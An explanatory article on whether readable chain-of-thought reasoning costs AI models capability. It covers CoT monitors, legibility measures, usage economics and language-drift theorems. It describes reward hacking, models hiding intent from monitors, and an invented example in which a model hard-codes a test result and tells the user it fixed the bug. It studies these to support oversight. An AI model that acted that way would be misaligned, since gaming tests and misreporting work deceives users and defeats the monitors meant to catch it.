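# Does Readable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Cost AI Models Capability? The Alignment Tax and Alignment Surplus Arguments

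## What readable reasoning is and what an alignment tax measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. The CoT may be a few lines for a sum or many pages for a hard programming task, and it often includes false starts and corrections. Most of it is in ordinary language, so people can read it to find out what the model is doing, and AI developers use automated systems to check it for misconduct. Some researchers expect a model with readable reasoning to be less capable than one free to reason in whatever way works, and they call the difference an alignment tax. Others think readable reasoning can make a model more useful on balance.

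### How training produces a chain of thought

Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting: they asked an ordinary language model to think out loud, and its answers improved. Developers of reasoning models go further and train the model to reason at length. A common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a recipe for training language models, introduced. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes a CoT and an answer of its own. A simple program then checks the answer. A correct one earns a fixed reward, and anything else earns zero. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to raise as

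$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

Here q is a question from the training set D, a is its reference answer, π_θ is the model with parameters θ, o is everything the model writes, and r is the reward. J is the average reward over many questions and attempts.

The output o includes the CoT, but the checker grades only the answer, so the reward does not depend on whether a person can follow the CoT. A clear derivation and a page of gibberish earn the same reward if both end in the right number. Training still changes the CoT, because each update makes the whole of a successful output more likely, including the reasoning. Models trained this way at large scale write longer chains of thought and solve harder problems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and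 colleagues (2025) attribute the CoT's readability to an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from human writing and picks up a strong habit of using words as people do. They warn that this habit may fade as developers put more computing power into training that rewards outcomes alone.

### Why safety researchers want to read it

Developers train a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. A reasoning model's CoT is under less of this pressure. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's activations, the internal numbers that pass between its layers, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. Both may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited a flaw in their reward, or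 obeyed malicious instructions planted on a website, have often written explicitly about doing so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

A CoT monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious for the developer to block or review. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's statement that its monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if OpenAI had been running it on them. OpenAI is judging its own safeguard here, and one it wasn't using on those agents, but the statement explains the interest in CoT monitors.

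Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its CoT. The first is that some tasks require it. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). A result computed in a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes something down and reads it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text. The second is that models tend to think out loud even on easier tasks they could do without writing. A monitor relies on this tendency for those tasks, and further training could remove it. The first argument is stronger, but its proponents concede that the steps that must pass through the text need not include the ones that would reveal misbehavior. The argument also wouldn't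 apply to models designed to reason in internal vectors (latent reasoning).

### Legible, visible, faithful, monitorable

"Readable" reasoning can refer to any of four properties. Legibility is how easily a human, or another model standing in for one, can follow the CoT. Visibility is whether the user can see it. Faithfulness is how closely it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from what the model writes.

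A model's reasoning can be readable even when its final answer is misleading, as in this invented example. A user asks a model to repair a program that calculates postage. One test fails because the program gives €12.30 for a 3 kg parcel that should cost €12.50. The model writes in its reasoning, "I can't find the pricing rule. I'll return 12.50 whenever the weight is exactly 3, and the test will pass." It then tells the user that it has fixed the calculation.

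If the company stores this trace and shows the user only the closing message, the reasoning is legible but not visible. If the user instead sees all of the reasoning, but it reads "rule null, 3→12.5 lit, tst grn", it is visible but barely legible. It may still be faithful. It may also be monitorable, because a monitor that has seen thousands of such traces could have learned that "lit" marks a hard-coded value.

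Or the trace might read "Postage rounds up to the next half euro, so I'll add rounding", above code that contains only the special case for 3 kg. That sentence is readable but false, so a monitor that reads only the CoT would miss the cheating. Finally, the trace might disclose the special case but give the wrong reason for it, citing a missing rule when the model was actually influenced by a user's note about a deadline. This trace is partly unfaithful, but a monitor checking for hard-coded answers would still catch the cheating. A monitor that had to explain why the model cheated would fail on the same text. Monitorability therefore always depends on which monitor is used and what it has to detect or explain.

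Real models show similar splits. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an open model, DeepSeek-14B, analyse computer code for security flaws. They found a direction in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence, of borderline statistical significance, that the written step reflected something that affected the answer. Yet a jury of three language models could not reliably grade the analyses, even when given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury matched human labels 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case it accepted an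 argument about a buffer overflow that was based on a clear misunderstanding of how C ends a string.

Even a legible chain of thought (CoT) that the model needs can leave out part of what decided the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested small open models on hard medical diagnoses that they got right less than 1% of the time without a CoT. The researchers then removed single facts about the patient and counted how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If a model succeeds in 50% of attempts with a fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its successes with the fact depended on it, since (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.2. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the models almost never mentioned that influence. A CoT that the model needs can also be wrong. *Correct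 Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school arithmetic problems often come with invalid derivations, and more often as the problems get harder, although nobody in the experiment was monitoring the model or giving it a reason to hide anything.

Legible text and monitorable behaviour may therefore carry different alignment taxes. Developers' recent statements also suggest this. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than its predecessors but called its CoT legible in the same report.

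### Measuring legibility and coverage

Nobody can yet read a model's computation well enough to score faithfulness directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, October 2025) therefore proposes two measures that are easier to apply. Legibility measures whether the person who set the task could follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage measures whether the CoT contains every non-trivial step that person would need to reach the model's output. A language model scores each from 0 to 4.

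The worked examples use a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A CoT that cites Pythagoras and computes the square root of 9 + 16 gets full marks for both legibility and coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" is perfectly legible but scores only 2 for coverage, since it skips the derivation. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility. The language rule is deliberately severe because a monitor should flag an unexpected switch of language. Neither scale penalises bad reasoning, so a CoT that digresses into an invented theorem still gets full marks if it contains the necessary steps.

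The team scored only correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably needed its CoT. They used two models as graders to check whether a grader gave its own text higher scores.

| Model | Legibility, marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash (%) | Coverage, marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro / Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 98.0 |
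| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 / 97.8 | 98.1 / 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 / 93.6 | 95.3 / 94.0 |

These models date from 2025. Both graders come from the same family, so the check for bias is only partial. Scores this close to the ceiling are most useful as a baseline for detecting a decline. They are also weak evidence about a model that is trying to deceive, which Emmons and colleagues leave to separate stress tests. The team advises developers against training on the scores, since a model might learn to score higher without becoming any easier to oversee.

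### What an alignment tax measures

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it does what people intend it to do. The alignment tax is what developers give up by building such a system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety and rationality, includes money, developer time, extra computing and lost performance in the tax. It describes two extremes: no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and a maximal tax, where alignment makes the system useless. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses: getting developers to accept the tax and finding methods that reduce it.

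Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into an aligned one fit for release. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment process took about nine months the first time, and he estimated three months once the tools existed.

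The argument over readable reasoning is mostly about performance, and here Leike offered a unit. Points on a benchmark are hard to convert into money, so he asked how much more computing the aligned model needs, when it runs, to get back to the baseline's score. If the baseline spends C and the aligned model must spend C′ for the same result, then

$$\text{tax} = \frac{C'}{C} - 1$$

Best-of-2 means generating two answers and keeping the better one. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the baseline, it uses 2C where the baseline uses C, and the tax is 100%. Leike also gave the example of a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, but he miscalculated its tax as 40%. A reader's comment on *[Linkpost] Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrected this to 30%, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.

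This unit works only if extra attempts can recover the lost score and something can pick out the better attempt. A program can do that for arithmetic, but a person may have to choose between legal memos or software designs, and C′ does not include that person's time. It therefore helps to separate the benchmark loss from the deployment loss. The benchmark loss is the drop in score from readable reasoning when the model works alone and a grader looks only at its final answer. The deployment loss is the net loss when people use the model for real work, counting their time, their corrections and the running costs. The monitorability tax is whatever capability or computing a developer gives up to get a more monitorable model.

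How large a tax is tolerable depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch suppliers easily. He would accept a far larger tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

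The legibility tax is an older, related term. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that when models were trained only to produce correct solutions, people short of time found those solutions hard to check. Training the models for checkability as well made their solutions clearer but less often correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in checkable form while keeping the answer. Both experiments concern the solution that a reader receives, which need not resemble the CoT that produced it.

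### Can the tax be negative?

A negative alignment tax would mean that the aligned system is also more capable or useful. A March 2025 LessWrong comment about readable reasoning called this an alignment surplus. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an earlier post on the same forum from September 2024, made the more general argument. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they liked. RLHF makes models less toxic, and every major developer uses it, including those with little interest in safety, because customers prefer the result. The post quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that such training improved large models and imposed a tax only on those below roughly 10 billion parameters. Leike had similarly noticed that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model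 to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, an advantage that largely didn't show up on standard benchmarks.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), however, cites work in which base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning tests, and other work in which RLHF narrowed the range of what a model writes. So alignment training can lower a model's benchmark scores and still produce the model that people would choose. The post's other main example is weaker. The post credits the gains of OpenAI's o1 model to rewarding each step of the CoT, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its public documentation that it trained o1 that way.

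Another commenter objected to the concept itself, arguing that an alignment tax cannot fall below zero. A developer who cares nothing for safety can still adopt any safety technique that improves the product and drop whatever part of it serves only safety. Under RLHF, for instance, that developer could tell the raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The best unaligned system is therefore at least as capable as the best aligned one. The post's authors replied that in some techniques the capability gain is inseparable from the safety gain, so there is no safety-only part to drop.

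Much of this disagreement is over the baseline. An aligned system can outperform the unaligned systems that companies actually sell, which makes the tax negative, but it can at most match the best system that anyone could build. The choice of baseline makes no practical difference for readable reasoning, since a developer who wants only sales would keep the reasoning readable if that made the product better. A third commenter argues that money spent on alignment is still a tax, even when it improves the model, if the same money would have improved the model more elsewhere. This point is harder to dismiss, and by its standard readable reasoning has to help users more than whatever the developer could have built by giving it up.

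## The argument that readable reasoning can win in real-world use

The claim that readable reasoning helps users this much began with a comment by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. The thread discusses OpenAI's post of the same name (2025), which reported that a language model could detect cheating by reasoning models from their CoTs, and that penalising "bad thoughts" mostly made the models hide their intent. Another commenter had suggested that customers might want honest reasoning because it lets them notice when a model has misunderstood an instruction. nostalgebraist replied that this matched his experience at work.

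### The example

In February 2025 he was trying to get o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to do a task for his job. The model could almost do it but kept failing at one part that looked easy, and he couldn't find a fix. He couldn't see the model's CoT. His only control over its reasoning was the reasoning effort setting, which could be low, medium or high (OpenAI, 2025), and he had already set it to high.

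On the 24th Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its CoT was visible in raw form, as Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains, and developers could set a "thinking budget" to limit how much it wrote before answering. nostalgebraist tried his task on Claude with different limits and read the CoTs. Claude got the troublesome part right if it had enough room to carry out the right procedure, and otherwise failed. OpenAI's interface withheld the text of o3-mini's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, so he could compare that number with the number Claude needed. He inferred that o3-mini had been writing too little.

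He then moved the task to Claude. He had no reason to think Claude was smarter, but its interface made it much easier to write prompts that used its intelligence. He concluded that, from a user's point of view, "CoT visibility is a capabilities improvement". He then applied this to safety, arguing that if a developer keeps the CoT legible and loses some benchmark points to a rival whose model reasons in internal vectors, the legible model may still do better in practical use. In that case, the "real alignment tax" would be a surplus.

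### What the example supports

This is one expert's account of one task. When he switched models, the visibility of the reasoning and his control over its length changed too. He also never got o3-mini to succeed, so his diagnosis of its failure rests on comparing the token counts of two models that may need different amounts of text for the same procedure. The diagnosis is plausible, and he confirmed it by experiment for Claude.

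nostalgebraist himself concedes that he could have managed without seeing the CoT if OpenAI had let him set its maximum length, since he could have tuned that number by trial and error. But he would first have had to guess that length was the problem. A prompt can fail because an instruction is ambiguous, because some data are missing or because the model has picked a bad method, and a user who sees only the wrong answer has to try these explanations one by one. In his case the CoT pointed him to the right one.

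The concession may be too generous. OpenAI's *Launching o3-mini in the API* lists a maximum output of 100,000 tokens, so o3-mini probably stopped early without hitting a limit. A higher maximum doesn't make a model write more, and Anthropic noticed that Claude also generally stopped before using its full budget. To fix o3-mini's early stopping, nostalgebraist would have needed a setting that made it reason for longer.

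He has a related complaint about reasoning models in general. With an ordinary language model, he would have forced the right procedure by demanding structured output, such as a list with one entry for each pass through a loop. A reasoning model applies that demand only to its answer, so its unconstrained reasoning may already have gone wrong before it starts the list. A visible CoT helps a user find a fault, but the user still needs a way to correct it, and Claude happened to offer one that suited this fault.

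The example also doesn't test legibility, because o3-mini's reasoning was hidden from nostalgebraist but probably quite readable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o, a weaker model, could effectively monitor o3-mini's CoT for cheating. The comparison was thus between two models that both reasoned in words, only one of which showed them. Nothing in it suggests that Claude's legibility had lowered its benchmark scores, so the example cannot show a surplus outweighing a tax.

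The example still has some bearing on legibility. An unreadable CoT is about as uninformative to users as a hidden one, so users would lose about as much if a company displayed reasoning nobody could follow as they do when it hides readable reasoning. This applies only to a company that would otherwise show the CoT. If it hides the text anyway, its users gain nothing directly from legibility, and the remaining benefits go to the company's own engineers and monitors.

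Readable reasoning can help someone debug a prompt even if it is not faithful enough to support strong safety claims. Anthropic declined to base such claims on its models' thinking because, as it warned at the launch, the models very often made decisions based on factors they did not mention there. nostalgebraist needed to see whether Claude had room to carry out the steps, and he could test that by changing the limit and looking at the result.

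### The replies

nostalgebraist was replying to a commenter who had named two obstacles to readable reasoning: developers who don't care about it, and users who might prefer reasoning that merely sounds nice. nostalgebraist's experience is relevant to the second. One participant in the discussion that followed took it as a reason for optimism and hoped that leaving CoTs unpolished and showing them to users would become standard industry practice.

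Another participant agreed that "in-tune" users would know how to debug a model from its CoT, but wondered whether they were only 1% of users, in which case the big companies would not care. This participant suggested educating the rest, perhaps through people who post tips about using language models. The reply was that shifting the whole market didn't look tractable, and persuading acquaintances inside the companies would be a better use of time. Nobody in the exchange had data on how many people read CoTs.

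Elsewhere in the thread, a participant predicted a tax rather than a surplus. They expected researchers to find within a few years that much more reinforcement learning turns the CoT into an alien but efficient language, and that models reason better in internal vectors. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning or fall behind. nostalgebraist's example can't settle this disagreement because it includes no estimate of the benchmark loss, and a surplus of a few points in use would outweigh only a small loss.

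### An account of a model in use

To compare the two losses, it helps to write down everything that enters into using a model. Let p be the share of tasks it completes correctly alone, and r the share of its failures that users repair, whether by correcting the output or by changing the prompt and trying again. The share of tasks that end well is then

$$S = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If a finished task is worth b, people's time for reading, checking and repairing costs t per task, and running the model costs k, the net value per task is

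$$V = b\,[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,] - t - k$$

A benchmark measures p. The benchmark loss from readable reasoning is the fall in p, and the deployment loss is the fall in V. Readable reasoning produces a surplus if the readable model has a lower p but a higher V. Readability could raise r or shorten t, though reading also takes time. Readability could also raise k. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes running a smaller model for longer to get a CoT that is easier to monitor at comparable capability, which takes extra compute.

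Even p is hard to carry over from a benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that about half of those that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, after adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what they can do. The study measured p by a stricter standard and did not measure r.

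The idea that the most accurate system may not be the most useful is older than reasoning models. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analysed a person who receives an AI system's recommendation and either accepts it or solves the problem personally. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the problem personally costs λ in effort and succeeds with probability a. A rational user then accepts the recommendation only if the system's confidence is at least

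$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

With a perfectly accurate user, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. When the system's confidence is below that, the user rejects its recommendation, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's result. A system can therefore become more useful to the team while getting worse on those cases, if it becomes more reliable and more confident on the ones the user will accept. On one artificial dataset, training a simple classifier for the team's benefit lowered its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points but raised the team's expected utility from 0.52 to about 0.6.

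The results on real data are less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues calculated the expected payoff from the classifier's confidence scores. When they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the team of user and classifier did slightly worse with the classifier trained for usefulness than with the most accurate one on all four real datasets. These covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The experiments also simulated users with formulas instead of testing people. The work shows that the most accurate classifier isn't always the most useful, and that training for usefulness is difficult.

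A more recent benchmark includes an estimate of human time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare work by OpenAI's and other companies' models with work by human experts on 220 tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. The team then estimated the time for an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it is not good enough. Writing H for the expert's working time, R for review time, M for the model's time and w for the share of attempts that beat the expert's own work, the speed-up is

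$$\frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

| Model | Attempts better than the expert's | Speed-up, counting model time only | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The ranking reverses completely. GPT-4o is by far the fastest model on its own, but an expert who used it this way would finish later than one who worked unaided. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones will have higher win rates. The formula can also estimate how much time a readability tax would add. Each percentage point of win rate saves about four minutes, or 1% of 404 minutes. A readable model that lost three points would therefore add about 12 minutes per task, which its CoT would offset if it shortened the review by 11%. If reading the CoT made the review 12 minutes longer,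 the user would lose about 24 minutes in total.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not test whether a CoT shortens review, and their estimate leaves out the kind of repair that nostalgebraist described. They acknowledge that they penalise the models too heavily, because a professional would adjust the prompt after seeing the errors and the next attempt would probably be better. But their estimate also favours the models by treating catastrophic failures like any others, although graders called roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

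Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent preprint, points out that with GPT-5's figures this procedure could never be more than about 3.6 times as fast as unaided work, even if every attempt were perfect, since somebody still has to review it. He also models the search for errors. In his model a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it costs R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later. A worker who knows q and checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate

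$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

as long as q is above that rate. Greater accuracy therefore saves the worker checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through. Making them easier to find does both, unless drafts are already nearly good enough to leave unchecked.

With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600) and an error rate of 10%, checking, repairs and missed errors add up to about 18.3 minutes per draft. Raising the error rate to 13% brings the total to 20.0 minutes. If the less accurate model's reasoning also halved the time needed to find an error, the total would fall to 12.4 minutes. Easier checking can therefore save far more time than three points of accuracy, but the halving is an assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether readers of a CoT gain anything like it.

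A CoT could also make people check less. In a small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, Lijo planted errors in 30% of short financial briefs. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was not a person and nobody read a CoT in this test, but a fluent CoT that inspires unearned confidence could have a similar effect. Measured review time would then fall, but the missed errors would turn up elsewhere.

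### Where the readable model breaks even

Some invented figures show how much repair a surplus requires. Model A reasons in a form nobody can read. It completes 70% of its tasks alone, and its users repair 10% of the failures by trial and error. Model B reasons readably and completes 67% alone. For A,

$$S_A = 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.73$$

B matches this if its users repair a share r of its failures such that

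$$0.67 + 0.33\,r = 0.73, \qquad r = \frac{0.06}{0.33} \approx 0.18$$

So B breaks even if reading its CoT raises the repair rate from 10% to about 18%. That seems like a modest increase for people who debug prompts for a living. The required rate rises with the size of the tax. If B completed only 60% of tasks alone, its users would have to repair about a third of its failures (0.13/0.40).

Time spent reading the CoT raises the break-even repair rate. Suppose a finished task is worth an hour of the user's time, and reading B's CoT takes two minutes. A user who reads it on every task spends 200 minutes per hundred tasks, which is worth 3.3 finished tasks, and the break-even rate rises to 28%. A user who reads it only after a failure spends 66 minutes, and the rate is about 22%. The second user has to know when the model has failed. A programmer with good tests often knows this, but a reader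 of a legal summary may not.

The calculation changes most when nobody is there to intervene. With no repairs at all, A completes 70% and B 67%, and the deployment loss is the full three points. Between these extremes, let h be the share of tasks on which a person can step in. The break-even condition becomes

$$0.67 + 0.33\,rh = 0.70 + 0.03\,h, \qquad r = \frac{1+h}{11h}$$

| Share of tasks on which a person can step in | Share of those failures B's users must repair |
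|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 10% | 100% |

Below 10%, B cannot catch up however good its readers are. Programming seems to be well above that so far. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 code contributions that AI agents made to larger or better-known projects and that were merged in May and early June 2026. Of these, 55.7% had a human reviewer on GitHub. At that share, B would need a repair rate of about 25% to catch up. The sample is small and includes only merged work, and a recorded review doesn't mean anyone read the agent's reasoning.

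To put the worry about the 1% in the same terms, suppose that a person oversees every task but only some users read B's CoT, and that the rest repair 10% of failures, as A's users do. If 1% read it and repair every failure, B ends up at 70.6%, still behind A. At least 9% of users would have to read it for B to match A, even if they repaired every failure. On these figures the doubt in the thread is serious, at least if every user counts equally.

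They may not count equally. nostalgebraist was writing a prompt for a task at work, and a developer who gets such a prompt right may run it thousands of times for people who never see a CoT, so one repair prevents many failures. Such repairs also weaken the result for unattended systems. Suppose engineers read B's failed runs afterwards and change the prompt so that a tenth of those failures no longer occur. B now completes 70.3% alone, slightly more than A, provided A's engineers, who can't read its reasoning, fix nothing. If they too remove a tenth of their failures, B's engineers have to remove 18% of theirs, the same break-even rate as before. The result for an unattended system therefore depends on whether anyone studies its reasoning between runs and can act on what they find.

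nostalgebraist accepts that the advantage may not last. A strongly superhuman model might choose its own best way of thinking every time, and a human reader would have nothing useful to add (though he expects that developers might by then keep legible reasoning out of habit). If reading B's CoT no longer helped, and its users repaired only the 10% that A's do, B would finish at 70.3% against A's 73%, and the surplus would have turned back into a tax of 2.7 points.

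## What it costs to train a model to reason readably

The break-even figures above are based on the assumption that a readable model scores three points lower than an unreadable one. The real difference depends largely on training. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, and a developer who wants a readable CoT may have to counteract those changes.

### Why the wording can drift

RLVR rewards only the answer, so it doesn't reward a model for keeping the ordinary English it learned from human text. Suppose a model solves the same arithmetic problem twice, once after writing "grooming the dog costs $40" and once after writing "dog 40". Both attempts receive the full reward, so training makes both phrasings more likely. If clipped phrases happen to appear in more of the successful attempts, the model will use them more often, whether or not they helped.

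A charge for length adds a push towards shorter text. A developer who wants cheaper answers can subtract a small amount λ for each token of the CoT z, so that an attempt earns

$$r(o,a) - \lambda\,|z|$$

With a per-token penalty of λ = 0.0001, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.8 after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.95 after 500. The model gets the same reward for saving those tokens whether it abandons false starts sooner, which makes the CoT easier to follow, or drops articles, verbs and explanations, which makes it harder to follow.

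Language drift is the movement of a model's CoT away from ordinary human language during training, and users already complain about something like it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, mention online tools that translate "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's models, into English. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original sentence is merely tiresome, but drift can also make a CoT misleading. A small model that Sullivan and Koller trained referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog, so a reader who knows English would misunderstand the CoT without noticing anything odd.

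### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller try to establish what RLVR does to language in general. They treat a model as a probability distribution π over pairs of a CoT z and an answer y, given a question x. They compare it with P, the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for the same questions. Their measure of language drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

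The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, one would take many texts that people might write, divide the probability that a person writes each one by the probability that the model does, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and infinite if it never writes something that people sometimes write. Nobody can calculate a real model's drift because P is unknown, but the theorems require only that P exists.

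The first theorem is that RLVR allows unlimited drift. Sullivan and Koller prove this by blending any starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the CoT people are least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the imaginary model's share of the blend grows, the reward never falls below its starting value and the drift grows without bound. They add that this doesn't show RLVR causes drift.

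The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example texts. If each stage of training fits the examples at least as well as the one before, the drift can't exceed a finite limit, which depends on the examples and the starting model. SFT therefore anchors the CoT to the examples, whether they are clear human solutions or another model's garbled CoTs. The limit may be high, though, and a particular SFT run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

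The third theorem bears directly on the alignment tax. Let R be the expected reward. For every limit ε on drift there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

The proof uses an ideal model that always gives the best answer. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give answers that it never gives. Blending a little of the ideal model into the best model within the limit ε produces a model that earns more reward. No model within ε can earn more than the best one there, so the blend must lie outside the limit. Sullivan and Koller infer that developers will have to accept more and more language drift for RLVR to keep producing more capable models, and they extend the conclusion to monitorability in their abstract.

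### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The proof never mentions the CoT. It needs only the answers to change, because the drift measure covers the pair of CoT and answer together. The measure splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \text{drift in the CoT} + \text{drift in the answer given the CoT}$$

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that people get 60% right, whatever they wrote beforehand. A model writes CoTs with exactly the same probabilities as people do, so the drift in its CoTs is zero, but it answers 99% of the questions correctly. Its total drift is

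$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01} \approx 1.18 \text{ nats}$$

If further training raises the model's accuracy to 99.9%, the drift rises to about 2.09 nats. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds roughly another 0.92 nats. The reward and the "language drift" rise together, as the theorem requires, even though the wording of the CoT hasn't changed.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They reply that on a task people find hard, people mostly write wrong reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model writes the same wrong reasoning but follows it with right answers, its words can no longer mean what they used to. This is a fair reply to the case above. A monitor reading such a CoT would learn little about how the model reached its answer, so the model would be harder to monitor even though the text looked normal.

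However, a model can also improve by making fewer mistakes in its reasoning. Suppose that 60% of human derivations are sound, that the answer always follows from the derivation, and that the model writes sound derivations in the same style 99% of the time. The drift is again 1.18 nats, but now all of it is in the CoT. The model's greater accuracy is in a sense a departure from human language, so it adds to the measured drift, but anyone who could follow the human derivations could still follow the model's.

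Drift can also be low when a model often writes gibberish. A model that writes as people do half the time and produces nonsense the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because everything people write remains at least half as probable as before. That is less than the drift of the model whose reasoning is clear and nearly always right.

A more basic problem with using the theorem as evidence of a tax is that the ideal model in the proof can write any CoT that ends with the best answer, including one entirely in clear English. If the constraint were readability instead of distance from human habits, the maximum reward in this formal setting would be the same with or without it. The setting allows every possible distribution, so it leaves out the empirical factors that might make a real network perform worse when it reasons readably, such as a fixed number of layers, a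 limited number of tokens, or a training process that finds an unreadable method more easily than a readable one.

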